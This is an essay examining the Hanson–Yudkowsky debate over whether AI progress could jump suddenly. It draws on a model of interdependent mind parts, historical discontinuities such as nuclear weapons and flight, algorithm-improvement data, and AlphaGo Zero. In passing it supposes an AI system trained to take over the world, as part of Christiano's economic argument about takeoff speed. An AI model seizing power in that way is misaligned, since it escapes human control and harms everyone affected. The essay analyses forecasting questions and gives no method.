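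Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it soon broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

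In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson compared minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city was organised, yet nobody understood that organisation as a whole. Nobody worries that a genius will discover a theory of cities, build a far better one and use the profits to conquer the world, because a city works well by "mostly getting lots of details right". Hanson thinks minds are also made of parts that depend on one another in intricate ways, and so improve best by gradual changes.

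Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), reprinted in *Our Future*, an online collection of his posts, applies the argument to the word "intelligence". Hanson imagines someone who fears that the discoverer of a general theory of "betterness" would become better at everything, including improving the theory. The fear sounds silly because "better" only sums up many different qualities. Hanson thinks "intelligent" works in much the same way, so making something more intelligent means improving many abilities separately. He allows an exception for someone whom a drug has left barely able to think, since removing the drug improves nearly all their abilities at once.

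The exception is more important than Hanson suggests. Lacking a key insight would have the same effect as the drug if it held back most of an AI's abilities. Hanson describes such restrictions as artificial, but an immature technology could easily have a serious unintended defect.

Hanson restated his case in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that a system that performs well on a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a small project can't improve that many faster than the rest of the world. He compared the fear of one superintelligent machine to imagining, in the year 1000, that a blacksmith would forge "industry" and wave it about in the town square. He also argued that people who do well on one mental test can tend to do well on others without having a single underlying ability, because if most tasks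 draw on many modules, scores will be correlated even when the modules vary independently.

Much of this argument is about whether one project can pull ahead, which is a narrower question than whether progress will be sudden. Hanson accepts that AI could greatly speed up the growth of the whole world economy. If a key insight spread to every company within weeks, no single project would dominate, but progress would still be sudden.

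### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He compared it to a chimpanzee trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", which still wouldn't know that Paris is the capital of France. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and seeing what the AI could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. He thought Cyc could still do only a little mathematics, since it could not sense, act or reason about probabilities. Hanson replied that replacing every word a person hears or speaks would ruin their conversation too, so people who plainly know things would also fail the test.

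Yudkowsky argued more broadly that architecture determines how fast a mind can acquire content. Chimpanzees know useful things that people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but they are not ahead of people in any science. In the 2011 debate, he compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a definite function, while Hanson continued to compare it to a city. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights, "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He admitted that this was partly intuition, based on his reading in cognitive science.

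Yudkowsky himself had earlier argued, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), that intelligence "is not the complex expression of a simple principle" but of a complex set of principles. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", a hope that one discovery would explain everything, and blamed it for many of the field's failures. On his account, a mind consists of specialised subsystems that depend on one another, as the body depends on the heart. Removing the heart stops the whole body rather than making it slightly less efficient.

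Yudkowsky believed both that intelligence has many parts and that a sudden jump was possible. These beliefs are compatible because the effect of adding a part depends on how it combines with the others.

### A mind with twenty parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a mind made of many simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. To add a block to a toy tower, for example, one agent finds a block, another picks it up and a third puts it in place. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of such agents and not from one principle, which fits Hanson's view. But the agents depend on each other, so if the one that picks up blocks is missing, the other two can't build any of the tower.

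A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a mind has 20 equally important parts, of which 19 are complete. Its ability, as a share of the finished mind's, could depend on the last part in two ways:

| Last part | If the parts add up | If their qualities multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 95% | 0% |
| Half working | 97.5% | 50% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% |

Hanson's example of a city is closer to the middle column, because New York without one subway line would be only slightly worse. Yudkowsky's example of a heart belongs in the right-hand column. In his 2021 comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he objected to the assumption that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights would have 95% of the later system's intelligence. He asked where to find the earlier paper that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a currency with a tenth as many transactions. He is right as a matter of logic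 that having nearly all the parts need not give nearly all the result.

In 2011 Yudkowsky remarked that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of him. Hanson agreed that one kind of AI, brain emulation, would have a sharp threshold of that sort. Brain emulation means scanning a brain and running a copy on a computer. The copy would be useless until it was fully correct, and then it would work as well as a person.

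However, multiplication alone does not produce a jump. If developers improve the last part by ten percentage points a year, starting from nothing, the mind's ability also rises by ten points a year. A sudden jump requires the last part to arrive nearly complete. This is the argument's third premise again, that partial versions are worth little. Whether the mind has 2 parts or 2,000, its ability is zero without the last part and 50% when that part half works.

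The model gives a different result if all 20 parts exist from the start in crude form. If each has quality q, the mind's ability is q^20. Suppose q rises by one percentage point a year from 80% to 100%. Ability then rises from about 1% to 100% in twenty years. It grows by between 22% and 28% every year, so there is no discontinuity from the earlier trend, even though the first year adds 0.3 percentage points and the last adds 18.

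In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky expected human designers, because they can plan ahead, to begin with primitive versions of all the necessary subsystems, working together as a "complete but imbecilic mind". That mind could then help to improve itself. Progress might become very fast, but because of self-improvement, not the arrival of a missing part.

People can also fill in for a part that an AI lacks. A program that writes useful drafts but can't check them still has value if someone else checks them. This makes the zero in the table less likely for commercial systems, though it would not help a system that had to work alone.

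### What language models changed

Lenat continued to believe that hand-written knowledge was necessary. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he argued that programs that excel at chess and Go are a long way from holding conversations on which people's lives depend. Large language models later acquired a vast amount of knowledge without his method. Lenat and Marcus write that these models learn automatically and quickly from large collections of text, while Cyc's staff had to identify and write each assertion.

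Lenat and Hanson were right that content is essential. An untrained network has its full architecture but can do nothing useful. Most of what it later knows comes from text that millions of people wrote, far more than Cyc ever accumulated. But networks learn chemistry, law and the fact that horses have heads by the same method. This weakens Hanson's inference that progress will be gradual because a mind has many parts. A mind may need thousands of modules, but if it learns them all in the same way, a better learning method can improve them all at once, which no single change can do for the parts of a city.

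Hanson also predicted in 2008 that if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge. Few researchers outside Lenat's company ever used it. Cyc's secrecy and difficulty may partly explain this, but ordinary text also turned out to be a much larger source of knowledge, and nobody had to translate it into logic first. Lenat's last paper proposed combining logic with language models so that each could check the other's conclusions. *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* (Marcus, 2023) describes that paper as a call for reconciliation.

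Yudkowsky's view of Cyc holds up better, since 30 million correct statements did not produce a mind. Language models also do better on his renaming test, because they handle words as arbitrary numbers from the start, so what they learn can't depend on names that only mean something to the programmers. But he had imagined a small team finding a few insights and building an AI that then absorbed the internet. Language models did absorb much of the internet, but they improved gradually over a series of systems and owed a great deal to scale.

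In 2021 Yudkowsky called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow". He thought it had memorised simple patterns across an enormous range of subjects and was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. If he was right, the last part needed for general intelligence was still missing, and GPT-3's wide range is little evidence of how suddenly that part will arrive. But if GPT-3's abilities were a crude version of general intelligence, the part was already present and improving.

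## Past inventions: how often a single idea caused a jump

Another argument against a jump relies on the history of technology rather than a theory of minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over Hanson's side of the debate with a 2018 blog post that revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In the post's section on the "secret sauce", Christiano argues that a single insight has rarely caused a sudden jump in past inventions, and that he sees no reason to expect general AI to be an exception. He considers past applications of AI the closest comparison, and says they depended little on key insights. He also asks people who expect a jump to name their best historical examples.

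Christiano argues more generally that a worse version usually comes first. It is easier to build, and a slightly worse general AI would have almost as much effect as a better one. He also gives an economic reason. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have raised half as much and trained an AI that would transform the world but not take it over. Someone probably would have done so, because it would have brought six months of enormous profits.

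He expects progress to be fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% when he wrote. He thinks history supports this view well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

In 2021 Yudkowsky listed examples of such jumps: the gap between humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, the transformer design behind modern language models, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Not all of them came from a single idea. Yudkowsky himself described AlphaFold 2 as many secret techniques that only DeepMind knew how to combine.

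Yudkowsky agreed that one can always find precursors, but thought they often achieve very little. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these "weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". The historical records of fission and flight are good enough to check his claim.

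### Nuclear fission

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of this in 1933. According to Physics World's *In search of claritons*, the theory needed only a flash of insight by then. But nobody could test the idea until scientists in Germany discovered, five years later, that uranium nuclei could split.

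Yudkowsky's point about precursors follows from the arithmetic. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a single fission leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions in total, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. That total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is 1.001, the number of fissions per generation grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. A bomb that falls slightly short of the threshold therefore produces no nuclear explosion. This is about as clear a historical example as there is of the argument's third premise, that partial versions are worth little.

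The usual measure of an explosive's power is how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2, or two doublings. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500, another 11 doublings. At the old rate, these would have taken more than 5,000 years. Using exact dates, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress, or over 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

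The threshold explains why nobody built a half-working bomb, but AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump mainly to atomic nuclei holding far more energy than chemical bonds. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes two other unusual features. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, probably spent far more than earlier research on explosives. And people seem not to have understood that nuclear weapons were possible until it was already well worth developing them on a huge scale. The second feature resembles the overhang in the argument's fourth premise, since the money and industry were available before the idea.

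The cost of an explosion did not improve in the same way. In 2014 dollars, each ton of TNT equivalent from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to produce, or $111,000 including development. A ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. These figures are rough, and they make TNT look cheaper by comparison because they leave out delivery and the casings and other parts of conventional bombs. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that one atomic bomb needed one plane, while the equivalent in small bombs needed many planes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs. Destruction per dollar may therefore have jumped even though energy per dollar did not.

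Grace considers whether cost-effectiveness might generally improve smoothly because projects become a little cheaper each year and people start each one when it first becomes a reasonable deal, so nothing is ever suddenly a great deal. This doesn't explain why the first atomic bombs were expensive. A few years earlier, most physicists had not thought a bomb possible, so nobody had rejected the project as too expensive. The first bombs might just as well have been very cheap, so their high price is weak evidence that other late discoveries will be expensive.

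Nuclear fission is a strong example of a new idea causing a jump, but putting the idea to use took a great deal of other work. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on factories and producing the material for the bombs. Fission was later used in power stations and submarines too, but all these uses rely on the same source of energy, so the gain was much narrower than the one the key insight argument implies.

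### The Wright Flyer

Before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, other people had flown gliders, but these could not stay up for long. Yudkowsky credits the brothers' success to their focus on stability and their use of a wind tunnel. They also practised with gliders, at first flying them on ropes like kites, so they could learn to control an aeroplane with less risk of a fatal crash. Their advantage came from several connected ideas.

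The record for the longest controlled flight by a powered aeroplane went from zero to 852 feet in a day. AI Impacts sets aside jumps like this one, which come from the first item of its kind. On broader measures of transport, the Wright Flyer achieved little. According to Grace, its top speed was about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909. Even if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been at most six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds.

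The large jump in that trend came in 1919, when a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster all along, but this didn't affect the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, about 10,000 times as far as the Flyer's best flight.

The 1919 jump required no new idea, and a forecaster who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen it coming. Grace finds the same pattern in the first intercontinental missiles, which cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile must be extremely fast to travel that far, so the first one to cross an ocean was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Both jumps resemble the payoff thresholds AI might reach, where steady improvement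 has a sudden effect even though no key insight is missing.

### How common large jumps are

Two famous examples can't show how common such jumps are. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 or 38 historical trends (Grace gives both numbers). The group sought out trends where people suspected a jump and offered rewards for suggestions, so jumps are probably less common in technology as a whole than in its sample.

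Grace counts ten events that clearly put some measure more than a hundred years ahead of its earlier trend:

| Event | Measure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Unclear; it began a rapid series of taller pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | The ambition of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
| Two Atlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | A technology already used on land finally crossed the ocean |
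| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | Perhaps demand for a weapon to frighten civilians |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aeroplanes reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Partly a new theory of how stiff a long bridge must be |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | A new source of energy |
| Intercontinental missiles, late 1950s | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | Rockets reached the necessary range |
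| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | A new class of materials |

A new idea or scientific discovery seems to have been central to nuclear weapons and the superconductor, and perhaps to the bridge. The year before the superconductor was discovered, researchers had found a related material that worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, compared with over 90 for the new one. Grace leaves open whether insights cause jumps more often than routine improvements do.

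The survey found five more clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events also departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too irregular for the departures to be remarkable. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought. There are several ways to express how common they are:

- About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump at some time.
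- In an average trend, the chance of such a jump in a given year was about 0.1%.
- About 14% of all the progress in an average trend came from such jumps.

The last figure is the most useful for general AI because it estimates the chance that technology reaches a particular level of performance by a large jump. It is probably too high for technology in general, given how AI Impacts chose the trends.

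The number of large jumps also depended on what was measured. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged two large jumps each, against 0.3 for all other trends. The survey found no jumps in measures of overall value, which take costs into account, but it had only three of these and the data for them were poor. This gives some support to Christiano, who expects smooth progress in what people most want to improve.

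Some of the most famous inventions caused no clear jump, so an idea can be very important without producing one. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used, and the previous drug was already fairly effective. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

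### Algorithms

The missing insight is supposed to be an algorithm, and algorithms can improve enormously from one idea. Suppose a computer has to put a million names in alphabetical order. A simple method, bubble sort, goes through the list again and again and swaps neighbouring names that are in the wrong order. A list of n names may need about n passes of n steps each, or n² steps in total. Merge sort instead splits the list in half repeatedly until each piece is a single name, then merges the pieces in order. A million names need about 20 rounds of merging, because 2^20 is about a million, and each round takes about n steps:

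bubble sort: n² = 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 trillion steps

merge sort: n log₂ n ≈ 1,000,000 × 20 = 20 million steps

On the same computer, merge sort can sort a million names about 50,000 times faster than a method that compares each name with every other. With a thousand names it is about 100 times faster, so how much the idea helps depends heavily on the size of the problem.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured how often this happens. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each for solving one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than before.

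After its initial algorithm, the average family had only 1.44 such improvements. Just under half the families improved little or not at all, but 14% improved so much that problems that had been impossible in practice became routine. For example, the steps needed by the best known exact method for building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up data, initially grew exponentially with the amount of data, n. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n.

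Computer chips improved steadily over the same decades, while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps. The share of the algorithm families that improved faster than chips on average was 18% for problems with a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

These results support the key insight argument more than AI Impacts' survey does, because they show that a single algorithmic idea can produce a huge gain. But Sherry and Thompson studied only exact algorithms, which guarantee the best answer, while machine learning gives approximate answers. People often used approximate methods before a fast exact one existed, so a theoretical breakthrough may have made little difference in practice. The first algorithm in a family was also often the most obvious method, so many of the gains were over something that nobody had tried hard to improve.

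One reader of Christiano's 2018 post suggested that a secret sauce might be this kind of algorithmic improvement. Christiano replied that he knew of no case with significant economic impact in which such an idea had also made typical existing problems about a hundred times faster to solve. If such cases were common, he wrote, his view would probably change a lot. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, looks like such a case. It finds the frequencies in a signal of n points in about n log n steps instead of n², a hundredfold gain when n is about a thousand. Engineers came to use it throughout electronics. But Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out a version around 1805, and the gain was limited to calculations of that type.

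### Can a valuable idea stay hidden?

A jump in AI would also require thousands of well-paid researchers to overlook the idea until late. In the 2021 discussions, Christiano doubted this because valuable technology nearly always takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it could be, the more people work on it. If many people have already searched an area, any large improvement that remains will probably take a lot of work. He thought the Wright brothers could get ahead because few people were trying to build aeroplanes, since an aeroplane had to become much better than the Flyer before it was worth much.

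Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but he thought a project might need 20 or 200 people. He also thought that groups of core researchers often stop getting more productive beyond about 50 people, and that a successful invention sometimes has no predecessor that could do much of the same job. In his view, Christiano also has to assume that general AI will cost something like $100 billion, that several groups will spend $10 billion first, and that the cheaper systems will already deliver many of the benefits.

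In his 2025 essay on a simple core of intelligence, Byrnes gives four examples of good ideas that people were slow to find: wheeled suitcases, the torpedo bat, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions. Wheels and bags are ancient, but wheeled suitcases became common only in the late twentieth century. The torpedo bat is a baseball bat whose thickest part is closer to the hands, where some players tend to hit the ball. It became widely known only in 2025, although professional teams had spent heavily on finding small advantages.

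East gives a similar example in *Insight*. China was mass-producing steel by the third century AD, but nobody built a bicycle until 1817, probably because it was hard to imagine how a person could balance on two wheels. According to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept secret how he made his microscopes, and comparable ones were not generally available until many years later.

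These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, but they are weaker evidence about crowded fields. None of these ideas was simple, enormously valuable and already discoverable while a large, well-funded field was looking for it. Few people were trying to invent digital money or the bicycle. Baseball was crowded and well funded, but a better bat gives a hitter only a modest advantage. Chain reactions were enormously valuable, but the long wait was mostly for the discovery of fission, after which physicists in several countries quickly saw the possibility.

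The strongest evidence that such a field can miss something comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. *On Really Trying* quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who observed that a competition's scores may stagnate for a long time until one team makes a breakthrough. Several other teams then often reproduce it quickly, without knowing how the first team did it. They evidently had the skill to find the idea earlier, and needed only to know that something better existed.

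Chollet's observation is better evidence for a sudden gain than for a lasting lead, since rivals catch up quickly. The payoffs are also far smaller than in the race to build general AI. But a crowd searches less thoroughly when most of its members pursue the same approach. If general AI requires an unpopular approach, few people may be working on that approach, even in an enormous industry.

### Whether intelligence is an exception

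Someone could accept all this history and reply that intelligence is unusually simple, so the average for other inventions does not apply. The strength of AI Impacts' answer, that many inventions are simple and few cause jumps, depends on how many are as simple as intelligence is supposed to be. The highest possible chance of a jump for a simple invention is:

chance of a jump for any invention / share of inventions that are this simple

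If 14% of all inventions cause a jump and half of all inventions are as simple as intelligence, then a simple invention has at most a 28% chance of causing one, even if every jump comes from a simple invention. If only a tenth are that simple, the same calculation gives 140%, so the 14% figure puts no limit on the chance. AI Impacts' answer is therefore strong against the claim that intelligence is fairly simple, but weak against the claim that it is among the simplest valuable inventions ever.

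Algorithms offer a partial check on whether a simple, useful idea brings a transformative improvement, and in Sherry and Thompson's data it usually did not. Most of the algorithms are short enough to explain in a few pages of a textbook, but only 14% of the algorithm families had transformative gains. Some of the others could not have improved because their methods were already the best possible. Leaving out the entire half that barely improved raises the share to about 28%.

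Fission suggests what would count as a good reason to expect an exception. In the nineteenth century, physicists could calculate that neither burning nor gravitational collapse would have kept the sun shining for as long as geologists' evidence required, so the sun had to have a much larger source of energy that nobody had identified. The equivalent for AI would be something that human brains do and that existing methods could not match with any realistic amount of computing power or data. But physicists could not tell from the sun's age when people would find the new source, or whether the first device to use it would be weak.

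## AlphaGo Zero and the 2017 dispute over simple methods

One of the jumps on Yudkowsky's 2021 list came from AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on games played by human experts. In October 2017 it published AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the old debate with Hanson, and Hanson disagreed.

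### How AlphaGo Zero works

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A game can continue in far too many ways for a program to check them all, so it needs some way to tell which moves are promising and who is winning. In AlphaGo Zero, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, one neural network does both. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates who will win. Training improves the network in a loop:

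1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that the search has rarely tried.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into its scores for the moves that led there.
3. The program then chooses a move according to how many simulations tried each one. These search probabilities are usually much better than the network's own first guesses.
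4. The program plays both sides until the game ends and records the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network towards the search probabilities and the actual results. The better network then guides the next round of searches.

The training step reduces this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the network's value v was from the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second, summed over all moves, is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search probabilities π. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but half the simulations try it, training pushes the 10% towards 50%. The third term penalizes large weights θ, so that the network does not fit its training games too closely.

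The program started with the rules of Go, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. Its first moves were random. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it won the 100-game match against that version. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The larger network won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

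AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played new ones more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49% for AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

### Was one idea responsible?

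Elo ratings express playing strength as a number. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, and a lead of 600 means about 97%. Silver and colleagues give these ratings for the main versions:

| Program | Date of match or paper | Elo rating | Chips used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
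| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

DeepMind trained four networks on the same self-play games and gave each the same search to separate the effects of two design changes. The first change replaced AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a residual network, which added over 600 points. Residual networks, which researchers had developed for image recognition, let layers pass their input straight on to later ones. The second change merged AlphaGo Lee's separate networks for moves and values, which added about 600 points more.

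Search made an even larger difference. When the finished network played the move it rated highest without searching, its rating fell to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. However, this test removed search only from play, and the network had still learned from search during training.

DeepMind (2017) said AlphaGo Zero was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Judging by the ratings, removing that constraint probably accounted for the smaller part of its gain over AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and used some hand-designed features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points above AlphaGo Master. The comparison is imperfect because the two programs may have had different amounts of training, but like the other tests,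 it indicates that several ingredients each made a large contribution.

### Precursors and a simultaneous discovery

The training loop belongs to a family of methods called policy iteration, which dates from 1960. Programs had reached master level at backgammon through self-play by 1994, and others had reached a weak amateur level at Go. In 2014 Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari video games. But they never used the network to improve the search, and the network played well below the level of the search it copied. This gives the argument's third premise some support, since half of the loop worked much less well than the whole loop.

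Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently found the whole loop, which they called Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow tree search (the "expert") trains a fast network (the "apprentice"), which then improves the search. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Starting from the same network, their method learned faster and played better than the kind of reinforcement learning used in the original AlphaGo. With an equal number of simulations, their program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier version of the program that had dominated Hex tournaments since 2009.

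Anthony and colleagues' program used the same idea with about 1/100,000 of AlphaGo Zero's training computation, and it still beat a strong specialised program. They published their first version after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper appeared, so this was more a simultaneous discovery than a precursor. It is still evidence against the picture of one team holding an insight that nobody else could find.

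### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's reply

Hanson had argued that most of a mind's power lies in its accumulated content. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, answered that AlphaGo Zero became stronger without using the centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI to need components from many specialised companies, but one laboratory built this system with a fairly simple design. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI improving itself.

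Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo lacked whatever makes people so general. He argued that if AI progress had to be slow and specific to each field even for systems with that ingredient, we should not see gains like AlphaGo's without it. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was a welcome addition. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson had claimed only that simple tools would not be enough, not that people had found them all, so one more was little evidence either way. AI had often advanced quickly in narrow fields, but average progress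 across all fields had been slow, and he thought human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool, because it replaced a complicated combination of parts that earlier game programs had needed. This seems right. If simple methods kept replacing complicated systems in one field after another, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's view, so a single case must be some evidence against it. But Hanson was right that a case from one board game is only weak evidence. AlphaGo Zero also still needed content, though it could produce its own by playing 29 million games, because a program can easily simulate Go exactly from its rules.

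Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long, but because of language models, not programs that play games.

### How large was the jump?

AlphaGo Zero was not a jump over the earlier versions of AlphaGo. Based on the dates and ratings in the table, AlphaGo Lee gained about 119 points a month over AlphaGo Fan, Master gained about 112 a month over Lee, and Zero gained about 36 a month over Master. The last figure would be somewhat higher if it were based on the date DeepMind finished Zero rather than the publication date. Any large discontinuity came earlier, when AlphaGo Fan overtook programs that had only reached a strong amateur level.

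The size of that earlier jump depends on how much of it came from hardware. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts called Go ratings "adjusted for hardware" a particularly important case to check. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year from 2012, and 300,000-fold in all by the time of AlphaGo Zero. Analysts of these trends have since treated AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as outliers. OpenAI lists expert iteration among the methods that made such large runs possible, since thousands of chips can play separate games at once. Expert iteration was therefore valuable partly because it let DeepMind use computing power it already had, as the argument's fourth premise requires.

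In experiments on smaller games, playing strength rose steadily with compute when the algorithm stayed the same. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points on every size of board. Jones had wondered whether there would be sudden spikes, which might mean that a network had hit on some key insight about the game, but found none. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similarly steady relationship in Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the relationship is regular enough for developers to plan how much compute a given playing strength will need.

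If Go followed the slope that Jones found for Hex, the 1,446-point gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero would be equivalent to using nearly 800 times as much compute. At tenfold growth a year, that increase in compute would take about 2.9 years. The gain took 19 months, so the discontinuity would be a little over one year. The slope for Go may well be different, and this calculation doesn't cover the trend before AlphaGo. The smooth curves also describe what happens after someone has the algorithm, whereas the missing key insight argument is about the moment of finding it.

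### From Go to other games

AlphaZero followed within months and used one algorithm for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that it reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the compute. AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with the same system, but had not investigated it. The group doubted that many people had been trying to improve on that measure. It would expect more jumps around AGI if the claim held up on a measure that people had worked on. The AI Impacts report on the Swedish chess ratings, which compare programs on standard hardware, does not discuss AlphaZero, so the ratings do not settle the question.

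DeepMind's next version, MuZero, did not need to know the rules. It learned to predict the consequences of its actions well enough to search through them, so it could also play Atari games. In its standard form, it needed about 20 billion frames of practice on each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

EfficientZero, published in 2021, learned Atari games from about two hours of play, though MuZero reached higher scores after much longer training. MuZero learned to look ahead using only rewards, position values and move choices. EfficientZero also learned by comparing its prediction of each next state with its encoding of the next real frame, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

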